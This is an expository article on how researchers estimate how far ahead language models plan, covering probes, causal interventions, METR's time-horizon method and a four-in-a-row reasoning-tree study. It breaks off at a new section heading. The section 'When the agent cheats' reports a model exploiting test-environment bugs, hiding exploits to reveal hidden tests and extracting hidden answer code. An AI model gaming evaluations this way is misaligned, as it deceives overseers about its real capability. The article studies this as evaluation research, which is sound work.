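# When behavioural tests and internal probes disagree about how far ahead a model plans

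## What it means for a model to plan ahead

A language model plans ahead when something later, such as a word, a move or the outcome of a long task, shapes what it produces now. Researchers estimate how far ahead a model plans either from its behaviour (the tasks it finishes, the moves it picks, its reaction when conditions change) or from its internal states. The two estimates often disagree, partly because people use "how far ahead it plans" to mean at least four different quantities. The evidence also comes from different models. Most internal studies use open models with up to 70 billion parameters and cover distances of a few words or moves, while risk assessments concern the most capable commercial systems, working as agents for hours or days.

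### How a language model produces text

A language model first splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at one layer for one position in the text is called a hidden state. When the model revises a hidden state, it can use those at earlier positions but not those at later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each run produces a single token and uses only the learned parameters and the text so far.

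This loop has no dedicated place to store a plan. However, later positions can use the hidden states from earlier ones, so a model could in principle choose a rhyme at the end of one line of verse and use that choice throughout the next. A reader of the text would see no sign of the choice until the rhyme appeared.

Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input, so the model can build on an intermediate result instead of having to reach the answer in one pass through the layers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this fairly cleanly in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had models play four-in-a-row, a board game on a 4-by-9 grid, and turned the written reasoning into trees of the moves each model had considered. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B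 produced larger trees and won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, with the same parameters. A plan may therefore be in the written text, in the hidden states, or partly in both, and a test that covers only one can miss it.

### Behavioural tests, probes and interventions

A behavioural test gives a model inputs and records its outputs. These tests are fast and inexpensive, and they work on models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Their main weakness is that two models with identical outputs can run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

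A probe is a small predictor, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read one chosen fact from a model's hidden states. If the probe does this better than a suitable baseline, the fact is decodable, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

In a causal intervention, a researcher changes a model's hidden states and checks whether the output changes. In activation patching, for example, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one hidden state copied from the first run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that hidden state was enough to cause the change. If the answer stays the same, the information may be stored elsewhere in the model.

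### Four quantities under one name

The task time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The best-known figures come from METR, an evaluation organisation, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on software tasks, then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on the same tasks. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent works.

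Lookahead depth is the number of future steps whose expected consequences affect the present choice. In a two-player game, a step is a ply, meaning one move by one player. Depth one covers the position after the model's own move, and depth two adds the opponent's reply. If a model mentions a position five plies away in its written reasoning but makes the same choice it would have made otherwise, the fifth ply does not count.

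The encoded horizon is the furthest future step, usually a token in language models, about which something can be decoded from the present hidden states. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a related method. It compresses the computation a model performs before its next output into a short code, then measures how much this code reveals about the token a given number of places ahead. In models that had learned to produce strings from a formal grammar, the code was informative mainly about the next few tokens, but on path-finding problems the early computation seemed to be devoted in part to the final token. The same method can therefore give a short horizon on one task and a longer one on another.

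A model's used horizon is the furthest ahead that its present internal representation of a future output affects that output, as shown by causal intervention. It is also usually measured in tokens. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could choose "rabbit" at the start of the second line and write towards it, or it could improvise word by word and look for a rhyme only when the line is about to end. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break, about six tokens before writing it, and that suppressing this representation makes the model end the line with "a powerful habit" instead. Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It also rhymed,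 with "habit", but its internal features for that word had a causal effect only at the last step. A test of rhyming would have scored the two models alike.

A model's used horizon should not exceed its encoded horizon, because a model can only use information it represents, although a weak probe may fail to find that information. The encoded horizon is commonly longer than the used horizon. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion hold information at the line break that is compatible with a plan, but keep relying on the last word of the previous line.

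No fixed rate converts any of these units into another. Human hours do not translate into steps because people and agents do the same work differently. METR notes that agents often take fewer actions, for example by writing in one attempt a program that a person would build up piece by piece. A long task also does not necessarily require deep lookahead. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault. An agent could make good progress on such a task by dealing with each fault as it appears, while a chess problem that a person solves in two minutes may require more foresight.

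Steps do not translate directly into tokens. A move in four-in-a-row takes a few tokens to state, but the reasoning before it can run to thousands. The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

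### Three agents at a fork

Suppose a road forks. The left path gives a reward of 1 after two steps, and the right path gives a reward of 10 after five. A map at the fork shows both paths and their rewards. Three agents arrive, and all turn right. The simulator works through the five steps on the map and compares the rewards. The habit agent has learned from many earlier visits that turning right is good. The note-follower carries a slip of paper with the words "go right".

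| Agent | Gets the 10? | Lookahead depth | Encoded horizon | Used horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Yes | 5 steps | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| Habit agent | Yes | 0 | Up to 5 steps | The turn only |
| Note-follower | Yes | 0 | Up to 5 steps | The turn only |

A test that only measures success cannot distinguish between these agents. If a person needs ten minutes to work out the right turn, each agent that takes it has passed a ten-minute task, and each pass counts equally towards a time horizon.

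The probe may do no better. A researcher would take the agents to many forks with different payoffs and train the probe to predict the payoff at the end of the right path from the hidden states at the fork. All three agents have processed the map, so their hidden states may well encode the distant payoff, even in the two agents that ignore that payoff when they choose.

Intervening on the hidden states gives a different result. The researcher replaces the states that represent the end of the right path with those from a fork where the right path leads to no reward. The simulator now turns left, while the other two behave as before.

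The note-follower's lookahead depth is zero only if we consider its choice at the fork alone. Somebody presumably looked five steps ahead to write the note. If the agent wrote it a minute earlier, after studying the map, then the agent and its note together have a depth of five. A language model that acts on its own written reasoning is in a similar position.

A researcher can tell the agents apart without access to their internals by swapping the distant payoffs, so that the map shows 10 on the left and 1 on the right. The simulator turns left at once. The habit agent keeps turning right until it has walked the path and collected the 1. The note-follower also keeps turning right until the researcher rewrites its note to read "go left", a change that has no effect on the habit agent. However, the swap changes both paths, so an agent that checked only the first two steps might turn left because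 it saw the 10 there. To show that the fifth step matters, the researcher should leave the left payoff at 1 and cut the right payoff from 10 to 0.

Psychologists have used this kind of test for decades. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, while rats with extensive training kept pressing, apparently because they had never experienced a bad result from the lever itself. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people. Participants learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with the rewards swapped, and chose between the two starting images. A participant who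 changed preference had connected the starting image to a distant reward without going through the whole sequence again.

The payoff swap also has a limit, because a learner can pass it without simulating any steps. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes a learner that stores, for each place, how much time it can expect to spend in every later place. When the payoffs change, this learner multiplies the new payoffs by the stored figures, adds up the results, and changes its choice correctly. It would choose wrongly if the researcher rerouted the paths instead, because its stored figures would be out of date. The human experiment included such a condition, in which the last images of the two sequences swapped places. A careful behavioural test would probably need both kinds of change.

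### A predictable future without a plan

The habit agent shows that information about the future can be present but unused. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which there is nothing to plan: a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, only ever adding two. When it has just printed 6, its hidden states presumably represent that number, and a probe that can read the 6 can also predict the fiftieth number after it, 106. Taken at face value, the encoded horizon has no upper limit, even though the model isn't planning.

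Whether a probe is evidence of planning depends on the baseline it is compared with. A predictor that sees only the printed numbers would also arrive at 106, so the probe gains nothing over that predictor by using the hidden states. Causal tests need similar care. If a researcher changed the internal 6 to a 20, every later number would change, even though the researcher had altered only the representation of the current number.

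Hanna and Ameisen require more than decodability to call something planning. Forward planning requires that an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. Backward planning requires that the same representation also shapes the words before the target, so that they lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might prevent the answer. This would be forward planning only, because "is" would probably follow whatever the capital was. A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" meets both conditions.

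### Two estimates and one decision

Suppose an assessor has to decide whether a company may let an agent work for a week with little supervision. Behavioural tests put the agent's time horizon at many hours, though METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. But a study of a smaller open model's internals finds no plan that reaches past the next few words.

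Both findings could be correct. The long tasks may need little foresight, the agent may keep its plans in written notes that the internal study never examined, or the larger model may work differently from the smaller one. If the assessor relies on the internal result and that result does not carry over to the agent, an agent that can pursue a distant aim will be deployed with too few checks. If the assessor treats the time horizon as a measure of foresight, the company may restrict an agent that only responds to its immediate situation. Six tokens and sixteen hours cannot be averaged, so the assessor has to decide which estimate to act on.

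## What finishing a long task shows

The behavioural figure in that decision is a time horizon of many hours. Its implications for planning depend on how METR calculates it and on what agents must do to finish long tasks.

### How METR turns finished tasks into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed the measure in March 2025 as a way to express AI performance in terms of human work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no usable human times, it relies on an expert's estimate. According to Fithian, this was the case for 29% of the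 228 tasks.

These people know little about the task beforehand. METR therefore compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, and expects someone who already knows the code to be faster.

METR then gives the same tasks to an agent, which is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns their results. The agent typically attempts each task six to eight times, starting from the beginning each time, and each run counts as a pass or a fail.

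The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails. If P is the chance of success, T the length of the task in human time and h the time horizon, the curve is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −s × log₂(T / h)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The slope s is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR fits h and s to the agent's record. When T equals h, the right side is zero and P is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

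Suppose an agent has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer than 8 hours, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the chance is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. For a 2-hour task, the log-odds are +1.2 and the chance is about 77%. The agent reaches 80% only on tasks of roughly 1 hour and 37 minutes or less. A second agent with the same horizon but a slope of 1 would reach 80% at about 3 hours and complete only 12% of 32-hour tasks. Although their horizons are the same, the second agent is more reliable on tasks shorter than 8 hours, and the first succeeds more often on longer ones.

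### How far the figure can be trusted

The largest source of uncertainty in horizon estimates is the choice of tasks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Long tasks are the scarcest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When METR moved to this suite from an earlier one with 170 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

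The March note contains a stranger example. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR edited the model's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon dropped to 9 hours, even though the record was now strictly better. A steep curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force a shallower fit, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks also cut the model's horizon, from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because it had done very well on a few machine-learning research tasks.

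The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on the whole, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

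In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's own correction lowers them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because an error that stretches every task by the same factor raises all the horizons together without changing their growth rate. The trend would be less secure if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

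METR's method also assumes that every doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted agents' results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method did. The curve's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mostly affects estimates for older systems. For current agents, the long end of the curve matters more, because Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours and the relationship could become unusually flat or steep beyond that point. Forecasts are even less certain. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit the data about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

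Most of these corrections are about a factor of two. An assessor who wants to know whether an agent can do roughly a day's work can probably accept that.

### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, came with a new suite of tasks, including some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase per year. METR had earlier measured about 6.5 months for the whole period since 2019, and about 4.3 months for models released since 2023.

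Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement and offer no clear feedback. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The summary also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is a little hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Either way, models seem to be improving at this kind of work from a low starting point.

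OpenAI found that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated frontier horizon of 26.7 hours with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% reliability. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. However, the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from a general index of benchmark scores, not a METR measurement, and the companies may not count success as METR does, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for an employee.

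The weakness on judgement tasks has at least two possible explanations. One is that these tasks provide less feedback while the agent works. An agent writing a program can run it, see what breaks and adjust, while an agent designing an evaluation has to anticipate how the design will work in practice. If this is the main reason, agents do well on long software tasks partly because they can rely on feedback instead of foresight. The other explanation is that models have had less practice at judgement tasks in training, because developers can more easily apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, where a computer can check the answer. If this is the main reason, the gap is weak evidence about foresight. The published results do not separate the two explanations. Researchers could do so by giving agents checkable tasks without the tools for running and testing their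 work along the way.

### When the agent cheats

Scoring rules can matter more than the statistics. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

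METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no runs left, so almost no data constrained the far end of the curve.

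METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

The right scoring rule depends on the question being asked. A company that wants work done as specified should count cheating as failure. An assessor who worries that an agent might pursue an outcome by any available route has reason to look most closely at the cheating runs. An exploit in an intermediate submission helps the agent only once it has seen what the exploit reveals and acted on it, so the behaviour at least resembles a choice made for the sake of a later step. It could also be a habit from training, like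 the habit of the agent that always turned right at the fork. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and METR's usual rule counts the run simply as a failure.

### Small errors over many steps

The time horizon can grow without any change in lookahead depth, for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times. Setting this to 50% gives

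n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Sinha and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing about 693. If each step represents five minutes of human work, the horizon rises from under 6 hours to about 58, even though neither agent needs to consider anything beyond its current step.

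*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's blog version of its original paper, observes that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. Compounding errors and poor foresight would each produce this pattern, so we can't tell from this observation which was holding the agents back.

The formula is too simple to describe real agents, but how it fails is informative. The table compares the formula with the earlier worked example, using an 8-hour horizon for both.

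| Task length | Success with the same error rate at every step | Success on the fitted curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 84% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 23% |

Real agents look more like the right-hand column. With a constant error rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon would have been nearly 4 hours. In METR's fit it was only a little over 1 hour.

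Repeated runs give a more direct test. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. Fithian found the same tendency across all the systems, with unanimous results for 83% of AI-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

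Failure depends heavily on the particular task. An agent that fails all six runs has probably met something it cannot do, perhaps at a single point in hours of otherwise competent work. The pass rate does not show whether the agent lacks a skill, always misreads an instruction, or faces a decision that requires more lookahead than it has.

### Feedback, notes and subtasks

The formula also ignores recovery. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Then only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the agent has an even chance of completing about 693 steps instead of 69. It can complete longer tasks because it catches its mistakes, even though it looks no further ahead than before.

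Software work provides a lot of this kind of feedback. An agent moving a shop's records to a new database might copy the list of customers, run the tests, and find that orders no longer match the customers who placed them. It fixes the matching, finds that the dates are in the wrong format, converts them, and continues like this through what would be six hours of human work. Each action follows from the latest error message. An agent that replans after every result only has to look as far ahead as the next result, although someone reading the finished log might think the whole sequence was planned.

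A small change to the job would make foresight necessary. For example, the agent might have to choose a storage format in the first hour, with a bad choice causing no trouble until the last records arrive. By then the old database is gone, so the agent discovers the mistake too late to fix it. This version might still take a person six hours, and so add the same amount to an agent's measured horizon. Human completion time doesn't measure how many decisions of this kind a task contains.

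A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job may also write a to-do list, or a record of what it has tried, to a file to reread later. Such a file often serves more as a memory of past work than as a plan. In the multi-hour debugging that METR describes as typical, an agent can make sense of new faults only if it knows what has already been tried, which it would learn from a log of earlier attempts.

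An agent that reads "convert the dates" on its to-do list in the fifth hour can carry out that step without holding the rest of the plan in its internal states. Because the plan is in the file, a short encoded horizon, such as the one found with the probing method Tele-Lens, is compatible with a time horizon of many hours.

Dividing the work into subtasks further reduces the need for foresight, but only if something checks the pieces. If the agent with the 8-hour horizon splits its 32-hour task into sixteen 2-hour pieces, it has a 77% chance of getting each piece right. Without any checks, and if the outcomes are independent, it has about a 1.5% chance of getting all sixteen right. The fitted curve gives 23% for the undivided task, presumably because agents already check and repair their work during a long run. If a reliable test follows each piece and the agent may try each one up to three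 times, each piece succeeds almost 99% of the time and the whole job about 82% of the time.

That last figure is too optimistic because it treats the retries as independent. GPT-5's record suggests that an agent would fail some pieces on every attempt, and one such piece is enough to stop the job. Somebody also has to divide the work into pieces that fit together, which takes foresight about the sixteen pieces but not about the thousands of actions inside them. A planner of this kind could look several subtasks ahead while planning almost none of the single actions, so a claim about lookahead depth should specify what counts as a step.

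METR does not count a collection of separate short problems as a long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could solve them in parallel. The parts of its long tasks depend on each other, which rules out agents that can only do many separate short jobs. But each action may depend only on earlier results, as in the database example, so an agent could finish such a task without anticipating later actions.

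### What passes and failures establish

Finishing a long task shows that the whole system (the model with its scaffold, tools and notes) can do the task. No probe result can overturn that. If an agent has legitimately finished week-long software projects, it can finish them, even if researchers find no trace of a plan in its hidden states.

However, finishing a long task depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. When METR moved its tests to different software, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly lower on the same tasks. The difference was small compared with the overall uncertainty, but it came entirely from the change in software. Success in one field also does not carry over to another. In January, one of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than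 those for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. The same author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

Some work is worth delegating to an agent only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR estimates that it would need about 300 diverse tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon, far more than it has. Its original long tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent can work unsupervised in an office for a week.

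Failure has more possible explanations than success. The agent may have lacked a skill or reached its text limit, the task itself may have been faulty, or METR may have marked the run down for cheating. The agent might have succeeded with better elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's best performance. It may even have planned well, since an agent that foresees all fifty steps but mistypes a file name in the third can get the same score as one that foresaw nothing.

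Measuring lookahead from behaviour requires a different kind of test, in which the best choice now depends on a consequence several steps away and the agent gets no feedback before committing to a choice. Board games and puzzles can meet both conditions, and also let researchers compare a model's choices with and without written reasoning.

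## What choices and written reasoning show

In a board game, a player commits to a move before seeing its consequences, and each consequence is a known number of plies away. Researchers can therefore measure lookahead in steps, as long as they define it by choices alone.

### Changing one distant consequence

An agent's lookahead depth is at least d if changing only a consequence d steps away changes its present choice. Let x be a situation, and let x′ be an altered version in which every path is the same for the first d − 1 steps and one path has a different result at step d. If c(x) is the agent's choice in x, then

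c(x) ≠ c(x′) means that the depth is at least d

Cutting only the right-hand reward at the fork was a test of this kind with d = 5. The agents needed the map because an agent can respond to a distant change only if it can learn of it before choosing.

An unchanged choice is hard to interpret because even an agent that looks ahead may have no reason to switch. If the researcher cuts the reward from 10 to 6, an agent that has looked all five steps ahead will still turn right, because the reward on the left path is only 1. For the test to be informative, the change has to reverse the best choice, and the agent has to understand the map. Language models also choose with some randomness, so the researcher has to run each version many times. If a model turns right in 14 of 20 runs on one map and in 12 of 20 on the other, the difference could easily be chance.

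A changed choice can also mislead. The test requires everything else to stay fixed, which is very hard in a board game because distant consequences follow from the pieces already on the board. To change what happens at the fifth ply, the researcher usually has to move a piece, which also changes the patterns the player can see now.

Those patterns can serve as a learned shortcut. In four-in-a-row, suppose the opponent has two adjacent pieces in the middle of an otherwise empty row of nine squares. If the player ignores the pair, the opponent adds a third piece and threatens to win at either end. The player can block only one end, so the opponent wins at the other. Counting the player's own move as the first ply, the loss comes at the fourth. One player might work this out by search and block the pair, while another might have learned to block such pairs without considering what comes next.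 If the researcher removes the pair, both players choose differently, so the test assigns both a depth of four.

The researcher can tell a player that searches ahead from one that follows a fixed rule by announcing that horizontal lines no longer count. The searching player then ignores a horizontal pair, while the rule-following player keeps breaking it up.

### From written reasoning to search trees

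A model's written reasoning is another kind of evidence, since a researcher can look for the future moves it mentions and check whether they affect the move it plays. Chen and colleagues did this on a large scale in their four-in-a-row study. They entered 27 models in a tournament, counting a model run at two reasoning settings as two, and had every pair play four games, for a total of 1,404. A player could put a piece on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom. On each turn, the model received the rules and a line of text describing the board. Chen and colleagues chose this game over chess or Go because those are so common in training data that a model might play them from memory.

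Outsiders could read the complete written reasoning of only 14 entrants, which produced 9,696 pieces of reasoning, or traces, in 1,092 games. For the others, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the companies return summaries that leave out intermediate steps.

GPT-5 then converted each trace into a search tree, with instructions to include only moves mentioned in the trace as possible future moves. For example, a model might write that it could play (2,4), that the opponent might answer at (1,3) or (2,2), and that (0,3) is another option. The tree would then have (2,4) and (0,3) at depth one. The two replies to (2,4) would be at depth two, and (0,3) would have no replies below it.

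GPT-5 could make errors when extracting trees from another model's reasoning, so a person also transcribed 140 traces by hand. The two versions agreed on the maximum depth in 98.6% of traces and on the entire tree in 75%. Where they differed, they typically differed by a single move. GPT-5 found 97% of the person's moves at depth one but only 84% at depth four. It added deep moves that the person had not recorded about as often as it missed real ones, so the extraction probably doesn't make the trees look shallower than they are.

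The trees were shallow. In the hand-transcribed sample, 800 of 1,150 moves were candidates for the model's own next move, and only 164 were at depth three or deeper. The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, ranging from 1.00 for the shallowest entrant to 3.48 for the deepest.

Entrants with larger trees won more games. To find out whether this came from looking further ahead (depth) or from considering more candidates for the next move (breadth), Chen and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted the win rate from both. Breadth had a coefficient of 0.075 (p = 0.0025). Depth had a coefficient of −0.015 (p = 0.82), so it did not help predict wins once breadth was known.

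This regression is weak evidence that depth is useless. It has only 14 data points, and the entrants that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate. It also compares models that differ in many other ways. A better test would be to measure which parts of a tree predict the move the model then plays.

### Which part of the tree predicts the move

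Chen and colleagues used a scoring function, h, that assigns a number to any board position. It adds points for the model's own pieces near the centre and for unblocked patterns such as two or three in a row, and subtracts points for the opponent's. They compared several rules for choosing a move from these scores, and fitted the weights in h separately for each language model and each rule.

The full-tree rule uses everything in the tree. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and passes the values back towards the present, on the assumption that each player picks what is best for itself:

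V(s) = h(s), if the trace looks no further than position s

V(s) = the largest V(s′), if the model is to move at s

V(s) = the smallest V(s′), if the opponent is to move at s

Here s′ stands for each position that the trace considers after s. The myopic rule ignores everything below depth one and scores each candidate by the board right after the model plays it, so that V(s) = h(s). The discount rule mixes the two. Where the opponent is to move and the trace lists some replies,

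V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × the smallest V(s′)

and the largest value takes the place of the smallest where the model is to move. The number γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the rule is myopic, and at 1 it uses the full tree.

Suppose a trace considers two candidates, A and B, and two replies to each, with the scores below.

| Candidate | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
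|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 and 1 | 3 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |

The myopic rule selects A, which looks better at first. The full-tree rule selects B because the opponent has a strong reply to A. Under the discount rule, A is worth 3 − 7γ and B is worth 2 − γ, so the choice switches from A to B once γ exceeds one sixth.

Each rule gives every candidate a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the candidate's value. In this example, the myopic rule gives A a 73% chance, and the full-tree rule gives it less than 1%. A language model's moves across many such trees show which rule describes it better.

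The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough usable trees. On turns where only one rule predicted the move played, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every entrant. Both rules still predicted better than a baseline that scored every legal move without using the trace, so the trees were informative. Knowing which candidate moves a model had considered improved the predictions, especially for models that considered only a few, but knowing what it had written about later moves did not.

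### Objections to the myopic reading

The scoring function might have favoured the myopic rule. Its patterns came from earlier work on human players and might capture what matters now better than what matters later. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a generic function that counts how many pieces each side has in every line of four squares. The myopic rule still fitted better for all 13 entrants, but γ was no longer close to zero for three of them. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at its high reasoning setting, 0.44 for the same model at medium, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Chen and colleagues describe these values as small, but each would reverse the choice between A and B. These three entrants may have made some use of what they wrote about later moves.

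Traces also often explore some candidates further than others. If a trace lists the mild reply to A and no reply to B, the full-tree rule gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 2. B scores higher only because the trace doesn't include the opponent's reply to it. A model that explores its top candidate furthest would often look myopic for this reason alone. The scoring function can weight threats differently depending on whose turn it is, which probably corrects some but not all of this bias.

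Chen and colleagues also checked whether their method could recognise a full-tree player. They generated artificial moves from each rule, using the real trees, and refitted both rules to the results. For 12 of the 13 entrants, the fit correctly identified whichever rule had generated the moves. This is reassuring if language models follow one of these two rules, but the check is little help with other possibilities, such as a model that acts on a deep line only when the line ends in a forced win. The analysis also left out turns on which the trace named fewer than two candidates, so it would exclude a turn on which a model saw a single promising move and followed it for five plies.

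The most important limit is that the "myopic" rule can avoid the loss at the fourth ply in the earlier example without considering any later move, because the scoring function subtracts points for the opponent's adjacent pairs. A model that chose its moves this way could pass a sensitivity test at depth four using a learned shortcut. In the main analysis, entrants that gave more weight to the opponent's threats, relative to their own, won more games. Good play in this tournament may therefore have come largely from recognising dangerous patterns. Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that the deep lines in the text had little influence on the move, but distant consequences may still have influenced it.

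### Deleting parts of the reasoning

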